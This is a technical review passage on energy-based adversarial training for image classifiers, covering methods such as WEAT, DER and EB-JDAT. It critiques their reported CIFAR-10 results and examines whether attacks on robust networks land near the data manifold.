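Weighted Energy Adversarial Training, or WEAT, comes from the 2024 paper by Mirza and colleagues. It doesn't penalise the energy gap. They had concluded that low-energy training pictures tend to cause overfitting while high-energy ones contribute more to robustness, so they multiply each picture's whole loss by a weight:

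w(x) = 1 / log(1 + exp(|E(x)|))

The weight is 1.44 at zero energy, 0.42 at −2.3 and 0.13 at −7.57. WEAT treats the weight as a constant during the update, because otherwise the network could reduce its loss by increasing its logits, which would lower the energy and therefore the weight.

There are two versions, and both use the TRADES penalty for predictions that change under attack. One adds the cross-entropy on the clean image, as TRADES does, and the other adds the cross-entropy on the attacked image. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of CIFAR-10 accuracy over five networks trained with different random seeds.

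| Method | Clean pictures | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.91 ± 0.14% | 52.65 ± 0.16% | 49.46 ± 0.20% |
| WEAT, cross-entropy on clean pictures | 83.36 ± 0.15% | 52.43 ± 0.12% | 49.02 ± 0.21% |
| WEAT, cross-entropy on attacked pictures | 81.00 ± 0.17% | 53.35 ± 0.07% | 49.75 ± 0.04% |

The best WEAT version beats TRADES by 0.29 points under AutoAttack, or 29 of the 10,000 test images. The difference is about one and a half times the spread of the TRADES runs. Averages of five runs vary less than single runs, so the gain is probably real, but it is tiny, and clean accuracy is 1.9 points lower.

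It is also unclear whether the weights caused it, because this version differs from TRADES in both its weights and its cross-entropy term. The other version differs only in the weights, and its robust accuracy is 0.44 points lower than that of TRADES.

The weights worked better on CIFAR-100, where Mirza and colleagues trained both versions with and without them. The table gives the accuracy under AutoAttack.

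| Cross-entropy on | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 24.29% | 24.88% |
| Attacked pictures | 24.59% | 25.43% |

The weights added 0.59 points in one case and 0.84 in the other, although the 24.59% seems to come from a single run. Mirza and colleagues also report a lower energy gap for WEAT than for TRADES during this training. But the axis of their plot runs only from −0.04 to 0.02, and a gap of 0.06, the full width of that axis, would change a picture's density under the network by just 6%. Differences this small seem unlikely to explain the gain.

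Loss scaling is a better supported explanation. In their 2025 paper, Mirza and colleagues found that part of the gain from WEAT, and from the similar method MAIL-AT, comes from scaling down the loss rather than from weighting some pictures more than others. Marginal energy is −2.3 when all ten logits are zero and can average −7.57 in a trained robust network, so under WEAT's formula a typical weight falls to less than a third of its early value during training. In plain gradient descent, multiplying the loss by a third has the same effect as taking steps a third as long. It also makes any separate penalty on large network weights three times as strong relative to the loss. Both changes can reduce overfitting, and neither depends on which pictures have low energy.

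### A penalty on the gap itself

The Delta Energy Regularizer (DER), from the same 2025 paper, is a more direct test. It adds a term to the training loss that targets the marginal energy gap, which pushes the network to keep its energy smooth around each training picture. Mirza and colleagues use it in both one-step and multi-step adversarial training.

In the reported experiments, DER prevents catastrophic overfitting in one-step training, even at larger perturbation budgets. In multi-step training, it avoids robust overfitting and raises robust accuracy. MAIL-AT and a method that drops images on which the model is overconfident also reduce robust overfitting, but they tend to lose accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas DER gains some. These results are the best evidence that closing the gap between clean and attacked energies helps, because DER acts directly on that gap, which had previously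 only been shown to correlate with overfitting.

But smoothing the energy also smooths the network. Two older methods prevent the same collapse without using energy. One adds stronger random noise to the training pictures before the attack step, and the other penalises differences in gradient direction within the budget. DER may work for the same reason, by making the network behave more evenly around each picture.

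The energy account doesn't easily explain the results of logit pairing, which penalises a network when a picture and its attacked version have different logits. As the previous section showed, neither energy can change by more than the logits do, so a network with well-matched logits has a small gap in both energies. Yet Mirza and colleagues cite work in which logit pairing and TRADES failed to prevent catastrophic overfitting in one-step training. Matching the logits at the points a one-step attack reaches evidently doesn't protect the points it misses. If DER succeeds where logit pairing fails, the form of the penalty, or the points where it applies, must matter as well as the size of the gap.

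### A joint model of clean and attacked pictures

Jiang and colleagues go further and build a density model of the attacked pictures into the objective. Their method is called Energy-based Joint Distribution Adversarial Training, or EB-JDAT, and Jiang and colleagues presented it at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, in 2026. It models a clean picture, its attacked version and the label together:

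log p(x, x′, y) = log p(y | x′, x) + log p(x′ | x) + log p(x)

Each term on the right contributes one gradient to the update.

- **h₁**, from log p(x), is the density term of a JEM.
- **h₂**, from log p(x′ | x), is the new term. It is meant to lower the energy of attacked pictures towards that of their clean originals.
- **h₃**, from log p(y | x′, x), is the cross-entropy loss of adversarial training.

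For h₂, Jiang and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of ( max over x′ of E(x′) − E(x) )

The inner search starts from the clean picture with a random change of up to 8/255 and takes five steps of the form

x′ ← x′ + (c²/2) · ∇E(x′, y)

where c sets the step size. This is the sampler of a JEM run backwards and without its noise, so it climbs to high energy.

The search increases the joint energy of the true label, while the min-max problem uses the marginal energy. In the confident attack from the earlier worked example, the joint energy rises but the marginal energy falls, so E(x′) − E(x) is already negative. Minimising this difference further would encourage even more confidence in the wrong label, and only the cross-entropy term counteracts this.

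The gradient formulas raise another problem. The paper writes h₁ as the gradient of the average clean energy minus the average generated energy, and h₂ as the gradient of the average clean energy minus the average attacked energy, then adds the two. Reducing the first difference lowers clean energies and raises generated ones, as it should. Reducing the second also lowers clean energies but raises attacked ones, which is the opposite of the stated aim. Either one of the signs is wrong or the experiments didn't follow the formulas. The code is public, so readers could check.

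The table compares EB-JDAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of two of the strongest adversarial training methods Jiang and colleagues tested. All three used the same size of network and no extra data. EB-JDAT needs a JEM variant as its base, and Jiang and colleagues tried it with SADAJEM and JEM++, which are both faster and more stable than the original JEM.

| Method | Clean pictures | PGD | AutoAttack |
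|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AWP | 87.74% | 60.16% | 55.52% |
| DHAT-CFA | 84.49% | 62.38% | 54.05% |
| EB-JDAT on JEM++ | 90.30% | 64.88% | 64.78% |
| EB-JDAT on SADAJEM | 90.37% | 68.76% | 66.12% |

The paper isn't consistent about these figures. The introduction gives 68.76% as the AutoAttack result, but the results table lists it under PGD. The energy-gap table lists 66.12% under PGD. The introduction also gives a lead of 10.78 points, which matches neither figure but matches a third AutoAttack result elsewhere in the paper, 66.30%. So the AutoAttack figure to use is about 66%.

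The EB-JDAT paper claims a lead of more than ten points without extra data, and higher clean accuracy than the methods it beats. That would be a remarkable result, because in 2024 Mirza and colleagues described adversarial training as having reached a plateau, with most recent progress coming from more data or better network designs.

### Most of the lead comes before the energy terms

Jiang and colleagues also trained the JEM++ version with some of the terms switched off.

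| Terms in the update | Clean pictures | AutoAttack | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only (h₃) | 88.95% | 62.96% | At epoch 41 |
| Cross-entropy and gap term (h₂ + h₃) | 89.84% | 64.69% | No |
| All three, gap term at half weight | 90.39% | 64.09% | No |
| All three at full weight | 90.37% | 64.61% | No |

Without either energy term, the network reached 62.96%, 7.4 points more than LAS-AWP. The full method leads LAS-AWP by 9.1 points, so about four-fifths of the lead remains without the energy terms. The gap term added 1.7 points, while the density term added nothing under AutoAttack but raised clean accuracy by about half a point.

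For robustness, the table doesn't support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the gap term is the key to bridging accuracy, robustness and image generation. They call the first row standard adversarial training, but ordinary adversarial training doesn't reach 63% on CIFAR-10 with a network of this size and no extra data, so most of the gain is unexplained. The cause could be the joint-energy search, some other part of the training recipe inherited from JEM++, or a weakness in the evaluation. Running PGD training with the same recipe would help separate these explanations.

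The collapse is another sign that the first row isn't ordinary adversarial training, which usually converges. It also makes the 1.7-point difference harder to interpret. Training normally lasted 100 epochs, so the 62.96% for the network without the gap term presumably comes from an early checkpoint, while the network with the term could keep improving. Comparing both networks at epoch 40 would show how much the term helps apart from preventing the collapse. Preventing the collapse is still a benefit, and it fits what Mirza and colleagues report for DER in one-step training.

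The size of the gap doesn't track robustness closely either. EB-JDAT's mean gap is 0.89, only 0.12 below TRADES's, but its accuracy is at least ten points higher. From PGD training to TRADES, the gap falls by more than 0.12, but accuracy rises by only one point.

### How far to trust the accuracy figures

Energy-based classifiers have looked robust before and then done badly in later tests. Grathwohl and colleagues attacked the original JEM on only 300 random pictures because their attacks took a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues read the paper as claiming robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, but their own test gave only 6.11%. They cite another group that got 9.29% with its own implementation.

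*JEM++* (2021) describes its method as about as robust as JEM, but Jiang and colleagues list accuracy under AutoAttack as 4.28% for JEM and 41.06% for JEM++, which never trains on attacked pictures. If the 41.06% figure is right, the JEM++ method gives a lot of robustness by itself, which might explain part of EB-JDAT's 62.96%. If it is wrong, the same evaluation may have overstated EB-JDAT's robustness too.

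The main worry with a new defence is gradient masking, where a network's gradients are of little use to attacks, so the network seems robust although errors lie nearby. Jiang and colleagues checked the JEM++ version for the usual signs of this, and the results were reassuring. Accuracy under APGD fell from 80.28% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.46% at 8/255 and 2.29% at 32/255, as it should when gradients aren't masked. Fifty steps reduced accuracy more than one step did (to 64.32% against 68.43%). Averaging gradients over random draws made almost no difference, so the network wasn't relying on randomness.

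FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, left accuracy at 90.52%, about the same as on clean pictures. APGD caused plenty of errors on the same network, so either FAB didn't run properly or the gradients it used were misleading. AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the overall robust accuracy still can't be higher than the other three attacks allow, but the test had one fewer working attack than it should have.

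AutoAttack also lowered the JEM++ version's accuracy by only 0.1 points more than PGD did, compared with about 2 to 8 points more for eight of the nine adversarial training methods in the comparison. The four attacks that Jiang and colleagues list do not include a targeted version of APGD, which would be an obvious one to try next.

EB-JDAT's accuracy was 64.46% under a direct attack but only 39.06% under transfer attacks, which use pictures attacked against a different network. An attack made without access to the network should do less damage, and the reverse is a common sign of gradient masking. However, TRADES also had far lower accuracy under the transfer attacks (22.57%) than under direct attack. A larger budget for the transfer attacks would explain both results, but the paper doesn't state that budget. If it was 16/255, the mismatch disappears, because a direct attack of that size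 left EB-JDAT with 30.63%, below its accuracy under transfer attacks.

Jiang and colleagues ran PGD and AutoAttack "without any defense specific adjustments". The lack of adjustments matters less than it would for a purifier, because EB-JDAT is an ordinary classifier at test time and an attack can use its full gradient. But independent tests of EB-JDAT, replications and attacks designed for it are hard to find, so for now the 66% is a promising claim from the method's developers.

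### Opposite assumptions, similar training

EB-JDAT is one of a few methods that combine energy-based models with adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) adds adversarial training to JEM++. Jiang and colleagues place it among methods that only add a robust classification loss to a JEM and don't model the attacked pictures. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (2026), Yin, Zhang and colleagues also set out to fix JEM's unstable training, poor generated pictures and weak robustness.

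Within this family, a better density model isn't always more robust. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022), which introduced SADAJEM, reports that using more sampling steps per picture during training raised clean accuracy but significantly reduced robustness. The suggested reason is that longer sampling produces pictures closer to the real ones, and training then raises their energy while lowering that of the real ones, which makes the energy steeper around the data. The smoothness of the energy seems to matter more for robustness here than how well it separates real pictures from slightly wrong ones.

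Two of the researchers behind EB-JDAT had already built a joint model of clean and attacked inputs, for classifiers that recognise human activities from the positions of a person's joints. In Wang, Diao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers*, the model is

log p(x, x′, y) = f(x, y) + f(x′, y) − λ · d(x, x′) − log Z

where f is the logit of the true label and d measures how far the attack changes bone lengths and movement. They justified it by assuming that attacked inputs lie close to clean ones and so "should also have relatively low energy". EB-JDAT starts from the opposite assumption, that attacked inputs have high energy and training must pull them down.

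Both papers start from different assumptions but aim to train classifiers to give attacked inputs low energy, and both report more robust classifiers. We therefore can't infer from the improved robustness which assumption was right, or whether attacked inputs were improbable to begin with.

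## Where attacks on robust classifiers land

Retraining a network changes the energy it assigns to an attacked picture, even if the picture stays the same. It also changes which pictures the next attack produces, because that attack follows the new network's gradient. If the new attacked pictures lie closer to real ones, the return to high density that Jiang and colleagues describe would be due partly to the change in the pictures, and not only to the change in the energy function.

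### Gradients that look like the picture

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they showed edges and other visible features of the picture, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. The researchers compared the plots by eye, without a quantitative measure, and described these experiments as exploratory.

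They also ran PGD on both kinds of network with the same budget. The attacked images looked like noisy versions of the originals for ordinary networks, while for robust networks they showed features of another class and often looked like real examples of it. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes the same contrast for attacks designed to produce a chosen class.

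The experiments allowed very large changes, though. For CIFAR-10, a change could have a total length of 4.7, which is 15 times the training limit and 2.7 times the greatest length possible under the customary 8/255 limit. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that changes of this size can alter the true class, in which case the new label may be correct. The off-manifold explanation is about pictures that keep their true class, and these experiments provide little evidence about where those land.

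Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested gradients without relying on visual inspection. They used a network's gradients to rank the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by importance, replaced the top 10% to 90% with a constant value, and trained new networks on the altered images. If the gradients identify informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does when random pixels are replaced. The gap between the two drops in accuracy grew with the strength of the attacks used in adversarial training. So the gradients of robust networks carry information about which pixels matter, but this doesn't show whether a step along the gradient leads to a realistic image.

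### Robustness to changes off the manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose that robust networks have such gradients because they respond less to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. To measure this, they add random noise u to a picture x, keep only the part of the noise that points off the manifold, and compare the effects on the network's output f:

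ρ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

For small noise u, the output changes by about ∇f · u. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the numerator of ρ is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold, and the denominator is σ²‖∇f‖². So ρ is the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold part. A network's output is insensitive to small off-manifold changes exactly when its gradient runs along the manifold.

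Adversarial training doesn't tell the network which directions run along the manifold, so why would it treat them differently? Srinivas and colleagues answer with a simpler method that penalises the squared length of the gradient. Since the two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, the training objective splits into

average of ( loss + λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖² )

A classifier that separates cats from dogs must change its output somewhere along the manifold, so shrinking the on-manifold part of its gradient, ∇f_on, eventually raises the loss. Shrinking the off-manifold part, ∇f_off, does not raise the loss on clean training pictures. The penalty should therefore remove the off-manifold part first. The researchers say they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training in general does this.

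Their CIFAR-10 measurements fit the argument. They trained networks with the gradient penalty, with random smoothing and with PGD attacks, and used an autoencoder to estimate the directions along the manifold. As they increased the weight on robustness, the networks' response to off-manifold changes fell while their response to on-manifold changes stayed about the same. When they increased the weight further, the on-manifold response also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

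The result is weaker than the claim that the gradients lie on the manifold, because it only compares responses to on- and off-manifold changes of a fixed size. If the manifold has 128 of the 3,072 dimensions, as in the autoencoder used to test the dimpled manifold model, a gradient with no preferred direction has 4% of its squared length along the manifold, and the network responds equally to both kinds of change. A network could respond slightly more to on-manifold changes and still have about 95% of its gradient's squared length pointing off the manifold. For half of the squared length to lie along the manifold, the on-manifold response would have to be nearly five times the off-manifold response.

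### Comparing gradients with the slope of a density

Srinivas and colleagues also compared each gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of the score, which is the slope of the log density of images in a class. This is closer to a density test because the diffusion model is independent of the classifier. On both CIFAR-10 and a small-image version of ImageNet, similarity to the score rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined.

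There is a theoretical reason to expect some resemblance. For a classifier that knew the true probabilities exactly, Bayes' rule would give

∇L = −∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x) − ∇log p(x | y)

As with the two energies, an attack on this ideal classifier only has to widen the difference between the two log densities, so the overall density could rise or fall.

The similarity measure, LPIPS, can't show which of these happens. It compares the activations that two images produce in AlexNet and was designed to match human judgements of visual similarity. It doesn't measure whether a step along the gradient would raise or lower the density. The density is also heavily smoothed. On CIFAR-10 the noise level was 0.5 per channel, or a total length of about 28. That is at least eight times the length of an attack at 8/255 on either of the usual pixel scales.

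Some of the class information in a picture may not concern the manifold of whole pictures. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the gradient of an ideal classifier follows only the parts of the picture that bear on the label. They added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction and put noise on either the digit or the letter. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the gap was much larger for the robust network. An attack on a robust network may therefore change the object and leave the background alone, and the result could look natural even if the whole picture is improbable.

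### Distances at an equal budget

Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison of where attacks land. They trained a VAE-GAN on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, passed every attacked picture through its encoder and decoder, and used the distance between input and output to measure how far the picture was from the learned manifold. All networks faced 40-step PGD attacks with the same limit on total length. On all three datasets, attacks on adversarially trained networks ended up closer to the manifold than attacks on ordinary ones, and they ended up closer still when the networks had been trained against stronger attacks. The paper presents these results as plots of the distributions.

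Their suggested explanation builds on Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. If adversarial training removes the tilt, the shortest way across the boundary leads towards the other class instead of off the surface. They tested this on two flat clouds of points in a plane. An ordinary network's boundary was tilted, and attacks on the network moved points off the clouds. After adversarial training, the boundary was less tilted and attacks moved points towards the other cloud.

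Their limit was 12 with pixel values from −1 to 1, or 6 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is about three and a half times the maximum at 8/255, an average change of roughly 28 levels out of 255 in every CIFAR-10 channel. A limit this large makes the VAE-GAN's own reconstruction errors matter less, but it again allows changes that alter the true class. They also discarded attacks that failed to change the prediction, so the distributions for different networks may be based on different sets of pictures.

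A short distance also needn't mean high density. A decoder reproduces broad, smooth changes more easily than fine noise, so an attack could have a short distance just because it is smooth. Measuring the distance for random noise of the same length, both fine and smooth, would show how much of the difference smoothness explains.

### Equal budgets and successful attacks

The answer may also depend on whether the attacks being compared have the same length or the same effect. In the dimpled manifold measurements, a typical successful attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a length of 0.30, with 18% of it along the surface, so it ended about 0.295 off the surface. A hypothetical attack on a robust network that has 60% of its length along the surface but needs a length of 1.5 to succeed would end 1.2 off the surface, four times as far. If both attacks had a length of 1.5, the one on the robust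 network would end closer to the surface, at 1.2 compared with 1.48 for the one on the ordinary network.

So adversarial training could turn attacks towards the manifold and still leave the successful ones further from it. Researchers who use a fixed perturbation budget also have to decide how to treat failed attacks, which are common on a robust network.

Tsipras and colleagues use invented data in a proof. Each input has one number that equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 95%, and many others that are each only weakly related to the label. The weakly related numbers follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at +η for one class and −η for the other. With 10,000 of them and η = 0.04, an ordinary classifier can get more than 99% of inputs right by adding them up.

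An attack on this classifier only has to shift each weak number by 0.08, which gives the weak numbers exactly the distribution they have in the other class. The first number keeps its old value, so the attacked input looks like one of the 5% of inputs in the other class whose first number is wrong. It is inside the support of the data distribution, and its density is typically about 1/19 of the clean input's, a small change for 10,000 dimensions.

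Adversarial training on these data gives a classifier that uses only the first number. To fool it, an attack must move that number across zero, and the smallest change that does so leaves the number near zero, where no real input occurs. Here, successful attacks on the ordinary classifier can stay in the data distribution, while the smallest successful attacks on the robust one leave it. Photographs may behave differently, but the definition of robustness allows this pattern.

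### Images made by a very long attack

If the gradients of a robust network lead towards real pictures, following them for long enough should produce one. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did this with a targeted PGD attack. They started from a random picture x₀ and searched for

the x within distance ε of x₀ that minimises L(x, y)

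where y is the class they wanted. The pictures were varied and often realistic. On CIFAR-10 they trained the network against changes of length 0.5 but allowed 30 for generation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is an average change of 0.54 per channel, over half the full range, so the limit hardly constrains the result.

Researchers usually grade such pictures with two scores. Both use Inception, an image network trained on ImageNet. The Inception Score looks at the labels that it predicts:

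IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·) ) )

Here p(·|x) is the classifier's prediction for one generated picture and p(·) is its average prediction over all of them. The score doesn't use real pictures, and it is high if the individual predictions are confident and the pictures cover many classes. It would be 10 if the classifier were completely confident in every prediction and the pictures were spread evenly over ten labels, and 1 if every prediction were the same.

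The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Liu and Wei used on purified pictures, does compare generated pictures with real ones. It combines the means μ and covariances Σ of the network's features for the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Lower is better, and it is zero if the means and covariances match.

On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, better than the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But their FID was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. On CIFAR-10, their Inception Score was 7.5, compared with 11.2 for the training pictures. Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch on ImageNet by noting that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples. Attacks often transfer between networks, so the pictures probably raise Inception's confidence as well. A high Inception Score is therefore weak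 evidence that an attack lands among real pictures.

The gradient of a robust classifier can also point to the wrong feature. One robust classifier trained to tell horses from zebras seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and attacks on it did not turn zebras into plausible horses.

The results also depend on the formula for the steps. Zhu and colleagues got better images of ships from the same robust classifier when they lowered only the joint energy instead of the full cross-entropy. With that change and their training method, JEAT, the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.50 to 8.80.

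### How much the starting point supplies

Santurkar and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the real images of each class, using the mean image and the covariances between pixels, and drew the starting image x₀ from it rather than starting from static. x₀ therefore has the typical colours and rough layout of the class before the classifier is used.

A comparison by Jiang and colleagues suggests that the starting point matters a lot. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The two WEAT rows have identical accuracy figures, so they seem to describe the same network.

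| Method | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| JEM | 38.40 | 8.76 |
| JEM++ | 37.12 | 8.29 |
| JEAT | 38.24 | 8.80 |
| WEAT, start built from principal components | 30.74 | 8.97 |
| WEAT, "informative initialization" | 177.92 | 3.50 |
| EB-JDAT on JEM++ | 39.67 | 7.66 |
| EB-JDAT on SADAJEM | 27.42 | 8.05 |

WEAT has no density term, but its FID is better than those of the JEMs in the table when the starting point is built from the principal components of each class. With the other starting point, its FID is far worse than all of theirs. The classifier's gradients at any given picture are the same in both cases, so the gradients alone can't explain the difference.

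A starting image built from principal components is the average picture of a class plus a random mixture of its main components. These components describe broad patterns, such as a bright sky over a dark ground, and a few of them capture much of the variation. The starting image therefore already has a rough layout, and the classifier only has to sharpen it. Otherwise the classifier has to create the layout too, and WEAT's FID of 177.92 suggests that it mostly can't. The two procedures may also differ in their later steps, so the starting image may not explain the whole gap. Mirza and colleagues (2025) combine a starting image from principal components with a rule for when to stop, and report that robust classifiers have to trade image quality against variety.

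Training also affects the quality of generated images. When Jiang and colleagues switched off both energy terms in EB-JDAT, its FID was 173.53, close to WEAT's poor result. Restoring the energy-gap term lowered the FID to 42.57, and adding the density term lowered it further to 39.67. The network without energy terms collapsed during training, which may have raised its FID. Still, the difference suggests that some networks can supply image structure that networks don't learn from plain robust training.

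An attack starts from a real photograph, which is a better starting point than any mixture of principal components. If the result looks natural, that may be mostly because of the photograph. WEAT's failure from a poor start also doesn't show that its gradients point the wrong way near real photographs, because generation experiments move an image much farther than attacks at 8/255 do.

### The comparison that would settle it

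The studies of gradients and generation don't measure the density of attacked pictures, and Kim and colleagues measured distance rather than density. A direct test would attack an ordinary and a robust network of the same design, using the same test pictures and the same budget, then score both sets of attacked pictures with one density model trained only on clean pictures. It should include failed attacks in the results and also report the successful ones separately.

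A diffusion model of the kind Srinivas and colleagues used could provide the scores. If s(x) is its estimate of the slope of the log density for all pictures, and δ is the change made by the attack, then

log p(x + δ) − log p(x) ≈ ∫₀¹ s(x + tδ) · δ dt

Adding up the slope of the log-density along the straight line from the clean picture to the attacked one gives the change in log-density without needing the partition function. Unlike LPIPS, the result has a sign, so it would show whether the attack raised or lowered the density. The calculation would have to cover several noise levels, because the amount of smoothing affects the size of the drop.

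Likelihood scores favour smooth pictures, as the house-number results showed, so a smaller drop in density for the robust network might only mean that its attacks contain less fine noise. A simple control is to add the change computed for one picture to a different picture. The swapped change has the same length and smoothness but no longer fits the picture. If the density falls just as much with the original change as with the swapped one, smoothness is probably the explanation. If it falls much less with the original change, and this difference is larger for the robust network than for the ordinary one, adversarial training has moved the landing points towards real pictures.
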